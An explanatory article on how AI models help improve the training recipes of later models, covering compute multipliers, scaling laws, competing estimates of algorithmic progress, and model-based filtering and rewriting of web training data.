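# Using AI to improve how later AI models are trained, and how compute limits the gains

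## What is a training recipe, and what is a better one worth?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the predictions improve. A training recipe is all the choices that determine the result of training, except how much calculation, or compute, the developer uses. For most of the field's history, people made all of these choices themselves. Developers now also use models they already have to write and filter training text, write code for experiments, and, in some projects, choose which experiment to run next. A successor model is one whose training an earlier model helped prepare. The value of that help depends on how much compute a better recipe saves and how much it takes to find one, since most ideas must be tested on expensive chips before anyone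 can trust them.

### The stages and the ingredients

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest, the model processes a very large body of text, divided into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave it one tenth, and zero if it was certain.

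A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers make it more useful through post-training, in which they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software makes successful behaviour more likely. Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than fine-tuning.

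*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a whole recipe in unusual detail, because the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the data, code and logs behind its six models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, for areas including search and scientific reasoning, merged their parameters into one model in a few minutes, and used fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps. The table lists the parts of a recipe and what the team chose for that model.

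| Part | What the developer decides | Largest K2-Horizon model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which texts to use, and in what shares (the data mixture) | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature, multilingual text |
| Tokeniser | How to cut text into tokens | A vocabulary of 250,624 tokens |
| Architecture | The internal layout of the model | 61 layers, most with 192 "expert" blocks, of which 8 work on any one token |
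| Optimiser | The rule that turns errors into changes of the parameters | AdamW, a standard choice |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change) and the batch (the text per change) | Peak learning rate 0.00014; about 34 million tokens per batch |
| Schedule | How settings and data change as training goes on | A warm-up, a constant learning rate, then a fall to a tenth in mid-training |
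| Reward signals | How to score attempts in reinforcement learning | A verifier scores the outcome in a sandbox, a search engine or a talk with a simulated user |

These parts depend on one another and on the model's size. In the K2 Team's small tests, the best learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. A developer who copies a setting from a small model to a large one without adjusting it by such a rule will probably get it wrong.

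Pretraining took most of the compute in that project, but it doesn't in every project. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four more weeks.

### Counting the calculation

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a handy approximation,

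C = 6ND,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which makes 2, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes 4. A model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹), or about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. (The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of each text, which matters little when texts are short.)

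Most large models today, including the one in the table, are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 570 times as much as the small example.

More compute gives a lower loss, and it does so along a remarkably smooth curve. A scaling law is an equation for that curve. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) writes it as

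L = AC^−α + E.

E is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and α sets how quickly it falls. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives this fit for a later Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters: L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^−0.177. The loss is 1.124 at 10²² FLOP, 0.981 with ten times as much compute, 0.885 with a hundred times, and 0.822 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

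Developers can plan with such curves. *Universal scaling law* predicted a large model's final loss to within 0.3%, using smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 saved checkpoints.

### The compute multiplier

Each training recipe has its own scaling law. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute, and the compute multiplier measures how much less. It is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the new one needs 5 × 10²⁴, the multiplier is 2. Sources name this quantity differently. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) use "compute-equivalent gain", Microsoft AI uses "efficiency gain", and Reflection uses "compute efficiency".

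A recipe's multiplier is more informative than its loss because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in training compute. On the Microsoft curve above, a recipe with a multiplier of 2 would lower the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP from 0.822 to about 0.808, a change of less than 2%. It would reach the original loss with half the compute.

To measure a multiplier, researchers train models of several sizes with the old recipe and fit a curve relating loss to compute. They then train a model with the new recipe and use the curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Post-training often has no comparable loss, so researchers use test scores instead. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* looks for a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger one without it, and takes the gap in their training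 compute as a measure of the gain.

Most multipliers are small. The standard way for a model to track the order of tokens is to rotate parts of its internal vectors at fixed speeds. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) let training adjust those speeds, which added 32 parameters. At 2.5 billion parameters, the standard method needed 3.4% more compute to perform as well, a multiplier of 1.034. At the smallest size tested, the multiplier was about 1.07, so it can depend on scale. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the multipliers at about 1.2 for frequent improvements, about 2 for medium ones and about 10 for rare large ones. He guessed in early 2025 that the total came to perhaps fourfold a year.

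Even small improvements to a training recipe are valuable. *Compute Multipliers*, a 2023 blog post, estimates that a 5% gain saves a company with 4,000 chips about $5 million, at $25,000 a chip. Companies rarely keep the savings, though. Amodei argues that a better model is worth so much to them that they spend the savings on training a smarter one.

If two changes are independent, their multipliers multiply. A change with a multiplier of 2 cuts the compute needed from 10²⁵ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁴. A further change with a multiplier of 1.5 cuts that to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a combined factor of 3. By the same arithmetic, about twenty changes the size of the one in *LeRoPE* would nearly double the efficiency of training. But independence is a strong assumption, since two changes that fix the same weakness cannot both deliver their full gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin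 of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a set of well-known improvements against an older type of network, first one by one and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from the combination was a factor of 7.9.

### The research loop

Laboratories find these gains by trial and error, in a loop that looks much the same from one technical report to the next:

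1. A researcher proposes a change, such as a stricter filter for web pages or a new layout for the layers.
2. Someone writes the code.
3. The team trains a proxy model, a small and cheap stand-in for the real one, with the change in place and the rest of the recipe fixed. Such a test is an ablation.
4. The team compares the result with the baseline's scaling curve and works out the multiplier.
5. If the change looks good, the team repeats the test on a "ladder" of larger models.
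6. The team adopts the change or drops it. An adopted change becomes part of the next baseline, and the loop starts again.

Reflection tested every change to Beam's pretraining recipe on a series of increasingly large models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Models below half a billion gave little useful signal, and the team treated efficiency changes of less than 5% as noise. A change also had to keep training stable and not worsen results on other tests. Under the 5% rule, the gain in *LeRoPE* would not count by itself, though Karypis and colleagues repeated one of their smaller comparisons three times and found the same winner each time.

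The evidence for a recipe change is sometimes mixed. When the K2 Team tried halving the batch size on three small models, the loss on held-out text improved by 1.1% in one and 0.4% in another, but got slightly worse in the third. The team still halved the batch size for its flagship model, partly because the training loss had improved more clearly.

A design that uses FLOP more efficiently can still take longer to train. Microsoft AI compared its own design, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, with a layout that has experts in every layer. The alternative had a multiplier of 1.03 when measured in FLOP but 0.82 when measured in training time on the company's machines, and Microsoft AI kept its own design. Loss is also only a proxy for capability, which is what developers want. *ArchSpace* (2026) used both loss and benchmark scores to select settings, because the settings with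 the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score. Microsoft AI still prefers loss for daily work, because it takes little compute to measure and because benchmark scores can shift with details as small as how a file marks the end of a line.

AI now helps at nearly every step of this loop, though not equally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. AI's ability to choose what to try is harder to judge. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and had its models suggest what to do next. A second model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments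 where the researcher could have done better, so this is evidence of progress from one model to the next, not evidence that the models have better judgement than people. People at the company still mostly choose the goals and decide which results to trust.

Proposing and coding a change takes little compute, but training the ladder of proxy models to test it still takes a lot. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model twice as large takes four times as much compute to train. One of Microsoft AI's ladder models has 6.1 billion active parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, the low end of what the company uses for most architecture tests, C = 6ND gives about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP for a single run. The pretraining run it was used to prepare for took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as about 280 tests of that size.

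### Where the chips go

Developers use experimental compute to test ideas, final training runs to produce the models they release, and inference compute to run finished models for customers and staff. These uses compete for the same chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same categories and estimates how much capacity five leading developers use. Published training costs usually cover only the final run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model cost about $6 million, while Amodei valued the company's reported 50,000 chips at around $1 billion. He noted that developers use the extra chips for research and for training other models.

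Models that help train their successors draw on this budget in two ways. Some write or select training data within a recipe that people designed. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote or rewrote. Microsoft AI allowed no synthetic text in pretraining and used language models only to decide which passages to keep from some of its sources. Other models work as research agents and change the recipe itself. A research agent writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next, and the successor may never be trained on any text the agent wrote.

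Supplying data and doing research also use compute differently. An AI that supplies data uses inference compute in proportion to the text it handles, which isn't included in the successor's training compute, C = 6ND. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters would need roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. A research agent needs inference compute to run and experimental compute for every idea it tests.

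## How much of AI progress has come from better recipes?

A new language model usually has both more compute and a better recipe than the one before it, so its higher scores don't show how much each contributed. To separate the two, some researchers collect published results from many years and fit an equation that includes both model scale and time. Others train old and new recipes side by side and compare the compute they need. In most of the statistical estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, while in the experiments it tends to fall by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The gap exists partly because some improvements save more compute in large models than in small ones, and partly because some methods include gains from better training data and others largely leave them out.

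### Estimates from published models

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the loss on a standard test text. They then fitted a scaling law in which time appears beside the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

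L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as a model gets more parameters and text, while a and b describe how it falls from year to year when parameters and text stay the same. Better recipes therefore have the same effect in the equation as extra parameters and text. Effective parameters grow at a rate of a/α and effective text at b/β. Since compute is 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates.

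On this fit, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), which later writers round to 3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement.

The equation assumes that a better recipe saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation. The versions that let α and β change over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose, so we can't tell from the historical record alone whether the gains depend on scale.

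The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes in any given year. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains that if the amount of text a developer uses is related to how good its recipe is, the fit can give a wrong estimate of how much the text itself helps. The fitted β was around 0.04, well below the values from experiments with a fixed recipe. Because β is the denominator of b/β, too small a value makes progress look too fast, by a factor of about nine on Whitfill's first-pass estimate. Correcting for this would lengthen an eight-month halving time to about six years.

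A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line through the points. The slope depends heavily on the level chosen. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. Comparing two models released close together can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

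*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects three of the main estimates: 3x a year for pretraining from the 2024 paper, 3.5x a year for all of training from Whitfill and two co-authors, and 10x a year for all of training from Ho's Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's essay also lists *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives a much higher estimate.

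| Estimate | Covers | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Mostly pretraining | 60 as a weighted mean, 16 as a median | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

These estimates share weaknesses because developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train recent models, and there is almost no public data on the compute used in post-training. Ho still thinks that "several times a year" is about right, since different methods all give that result, but finds 10x a year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later recipe would be about a million times as efficient, and their architectures don't look different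 enough to account for that.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind this progress. They took Ho's 2024 paper to imply a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. They first measured each component's compute multiplier using ablations of a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Common learning-rate schedules performed almost identically. Newer activation functions (the simple non-linear steps inside each layer) and ways of tracking token order helped a little. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and the choice of optimiser had larger effects, but each was less than a factor of 2.

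All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer, gave the factor of 7.9 mentioned earlier. The team then multiplied this by rough figures from other research: 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers. That brought the total to about 76, which was still almost 300 times too small.

Most of the missing gain turned up when they repeated the comparison at different sizes. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range, and fitted a curve to each family. Above a floor of 1.9, the Transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. If we set the two losses equal and solve for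 the compute, the Transformer's multiplier over an LSTM trained with compute C is proportional to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The measured multiplier was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one, and the curves imply about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. But a Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements save a roughly constant share of compute at any size.

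A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they built. The two rules give similar results at the small scales Kaplan's team tested, but following Kaplan's wastes more compute as budgets grow.

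For a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, their curves give a gain of 352x from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6x from everything else. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two gains, which depend on training scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same method gives a total of about 20x for the whole period, less than the 32x hardware improvement that Moore's law would imply over ten years.

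A yearly rate of improvement can therefore reflect larger models rather than new inventions. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017, changed nothing else, and trained larger models every year, their recipe would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers, because the multiplier over ordinary Transformers is fixed at 2.

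The exact total is sensitive to assumptions. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure comes from extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. When the team made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap.

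Other evidence suggests the team may have counted too few changes as scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute. The advantage is 7x at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but neither supports a constant factor of 2.

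### Better data or better algorithms?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all the progress that compute can't explain. In the 2025 blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argued that the name is misleading because much of this progress comes from data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, close to what benchmarks test. Millidge based this argument on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

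In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model setup (an architecture, an optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text. The setups ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out web pages likely to improve a model. The researchers trained combinations of setups and collections at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens each time. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

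At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 setup to the 2025 setup gave 3.7. The researchers also scored every combination of setup and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A formula that added one effect for the setup and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better text seems to help old and new setups by similar amounts. But changing both together gave a compute multiplier of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, which is less than the 44x from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

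To explain why 1.57x is so far below Ho's 3x, the researchers point first to scale, since their models were too small to benefit from improvements that matter mainly in large models or with long texts. They also kept the tokeniser fixed, and some newer techniques reduce the compute needed to run a model, which doesn't count as a saving in training. Their choice of texts and tests matters too. The Pile, a varied collection with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so they consider the multiplier for model setups less certain than its error bars suggest.

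They also warn against concluding that work on architectures and optimisers mattered little. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory, which a comparison of small models doesn't show. Data selection may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large one needs so much text that, with strict filtering, it would have to train on the same text dozens of times.

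*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that, for models that learn from captioned images, the best share of the data to keep depends on the amount of training. With little training, keeping only the highest-quality 10–20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With twenty times as much training, the order reversed.

The choice of text still makes a clear difference in much larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using nearly 5,000 times the largest compute budget in the 2019–2025 comparison. Models trained on three web collections averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 across ten tests. The gap of about seven points between the best and worst was larger than the gain from the new architectural feature the paper was testing. The highest-scoring collection included text that a model had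 rewritten.

Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), gives more weight to how developers use their data than to its quality. Gundlach studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With the data fixed, compute efficiency had improved about 1.6x a year since GPT-2, or roughly 30x in total. Data-related gains raise the total to about 300x, but Gundlach attributes only a factor of 2 to 4 to better text. Some of the rest comes from using data better than OpenAI did with GPT-2, which it probably trained on the same text about ten times over and with a poor balance between tokens and parameters.

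Some of this disagreement comes from measuring progress in different ways. Ho's 2024 estimate and the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues both use loss on a fixed text. Training on many worked mathematics problems may barely reduce that loss, even if it greatly improves a model's scores on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmark gains are large partly because developers choose data that resembles the tests. Algorithms could therefore explain most of the fall in loss while data explains most of the rise in benchmark scores.

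### The argument from hardware utilisation

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), doubts that algorithms have improved nearly as fast as the usual figures suggest. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, attributes about a tenfold improvement since 2018 to architectures, optimisers and similar changes, not counting the Transformer itself. That is around 30% a year, whereas Amodei guessed fourfold a year.

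Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's training software uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. The company buys more chips, the extra communication between them cuts utilisation to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The company counts the same gain twice if it records this as a 1.5x improvement in its algorithms and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute.

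Published utilisation figures fit this account: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 (on a single chip), 46% for PaLM in 2022, 55% for MegaScale and about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Utilisation varied by less than a factor of 2 while the number of chips in a run grew into the thousands. The first version of Byrnes's essay allowed for up to 20x from this kind of engineering. A critic used these figures to argue that the true contribution was about 2x, and Byrnes revised the essay to stress that the gains from such work have an upper limit.

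The same critic thought Byrnes had underrated new algorithms, because the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues covered only a handful of changes. Recent models from DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi use dozens more, including an optimiser, Muon, that may be worth 2x by itself. Members of the Gundlach team replied that they had deliberately stopped at 2023. The critic also pointed to Gopher, a 2021 model that matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about twenty times as much text from books. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because Gopher's developers changed the data and the training methods together.

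### Where automated research would pay most

If most of the gains come from data, AI systems that do research could probably speed them up a great deal, since an agent can test many data filters on small models without much deep insight. Ho's Epoch AI essay adds that better data may allow progress without larger training runs, and notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little. But most of the collections in the 2019–2025 comparison were selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and selecting from the same archive can produce only limited gains. Further progress would depend more on new material, including text and practice tasks that models write.

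If a few scale-dependent inventions matter most, agents that can run only small experiments could easily miss the next one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several known advances in a small model, and the ones that help mainly at large scale either had no effect or made the model slightly worse. To avoid this, agents would need large experiments or a reliable way to predict large-scale results from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute would slow both the discovery of such inventions and the benefits from them.

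Forethought thinks the evidence could support either lower or higher expectations. Progress at a fixed level of compute has been slower than the usual estimates suggest, which is a reason to expect less from automated research if compute stops growing. But if each new scale makes different ideas worthwhile, we can't infer much from past progress about how many remain. Good ideas may also become easier to spot as scale grows, since even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

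Small refinements and faster software are easier for agents to test, because a modest experiment or a timed run is often enough. But the possible gains are more limited, because savings from separate refinements overlap, and software that already uses 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on that chip.

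## How do models filter and rewrite the data that later models learn from?

Existing models already supply better training data in large quantities. They score web pages so that developers can leave out the poor ones, and they rewrite pages in forms that are easier for later models to learn from. Common Crawl, the usual source of these pages, holds hundreds of trillions of tokens but is full of menus, gibberish and repeated pages.

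### A small classifier for the whole web

Developers used to clean web text mostly with hand-written rules, such as dropping every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, added the judgement of a language model. They started from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that they had already cleaned with rules, and picked out its educational pages, which they released as FineWeb-Edu:

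1. A large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.
2. The team trained a small classifier to predict the grades. An existing model turned each page into a list of numbers, and the team fitted a linear formula from those numbers to the grade, using 410,000 of the graded pages.
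3. They checked the classifier on the other 50,000 pages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that are right with the share of good pages it finds, was 82%.
4. The classifier graded all of FineWeb, and the team kept the pages with a grade of at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

Grading the whole collection with the large model would have taken far more compute. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to process the collection's 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly two-thirds of the compute Reflection used to pretrain Beam. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports training times that imply about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour for one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that rate, the large model would need 1.4 million chip-hours for the whole collection and, assuming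 1,000 tokens a page, about 43 for the sample. The small classifier graded the whole collection in 6,000 chip-hours.

To test the filter, the team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, were generally worse at predicting text from Reddit and Twitter. Filtering for school material probably helps most on tests that resemble school exams.

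### What counts as a good page?

Li and colleagues compared seven kinds of filter by training the same model on the pages each one kept. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised the average score on 22 tasks from 27.5 to 28.6. The best filter, fastText, raised it to 30.2. FastText is a tiny classifier that uses little more than the words and word pairs on a page. The team trained it to distinguish random web pages from good examples, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Using Wikipedia articles as the good examples instead lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 41.0 to 35.7. People's judgements of page quality were of little use for picking training data.

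The resulting collection, DCLM, keeps the top-scoring 10% of pages. In the team's own comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 billion of its tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. It is less clear what the classifier has learned to recognise. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines pages with unexpected scores and suggests that the classifier responds to symbols common in the instruction data but rare elsewhere, and that it is too small to detect whether a text is coherent.

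Strict filtering also leaves so little text that large models must train on it repeatedly. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu each discard about 90% of the data, and about 80% of what they keep is near-duplicates. Repeating text helps much less after about four passes. At Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to keep more of the web in *Nemotron-CC*. They combined the DCLM classifier with two new ones, trained on grades from two large models, and gave each page the highest of its three scores. They then continued training a partly trained model on pages from each score band and used its test results to sort the bands into five tiers. Finally, a 12-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from the top and bottom tiers.

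The table gives their results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the collection under test.

| Collection | Total tokens | Distinct real tokens | Synthetic tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | None | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | None | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 53.0% | 57.8% |
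| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 59.0% | 60.1% |

The full collection roughly matched DCLM on MMLU and contains more than four times as much distinct real text as DCLM. The high-quality part did better, but nearly half of it is questions and answers that a model wrote. Some of the questions are multiple-choice, like those in MMLU, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain.

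Open recipes from 2025 still rely on small classifiers. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) chose fastText for its speed and tested it with the same kinds of good examples that DCLM used. *Olmo 3* (2025) used quality scores to decide how often to repeat each page. This worked better than a single quality cut-off at every level of repetition tested.

The larger change is how much text models now write. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an opinion piece published on Hugging Face, synthetic text makes up over 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens of Arcee AI's Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion produced by rewriting and reformatting web text. People still set most of the rules for choosing and rewriting text, though researchers have begun to test agents at that job.

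### Rewriting pages

A developer can rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it, or produce several versions of a good one. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) developed this method for pretraining on web text. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to restate passages in one of four styles: words a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-like English, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. They kept each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when rewriting longer ones. They then mixed real and rewritten text in equal parts so that the model trained on the mix would still learn to handle typos and messy pages.

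A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 85 billion tokens of real text and rewrites of that text, averaged 49.4% on eight tests. Training on the real text alone gave 47.4%, and training on twice as much real text gave 47.3%. The team estimated that rewriting made pretraining about three times as fast.

The method soon spread. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report heavy use of rewriting or gains from it. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the paper presents the company's own method, which combines many kinds of rewriting. With the resulting data, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens to match the score that the same kind of model reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web collection. Rewriting explains only part of this 7.7-fold reduction, because the company started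 from a well-filtered part of DCLM. Compared with Nvidia's rewritten text, the reduction was 2.7-fold. Both figures count only training tokens, not the compute used for rewriting.

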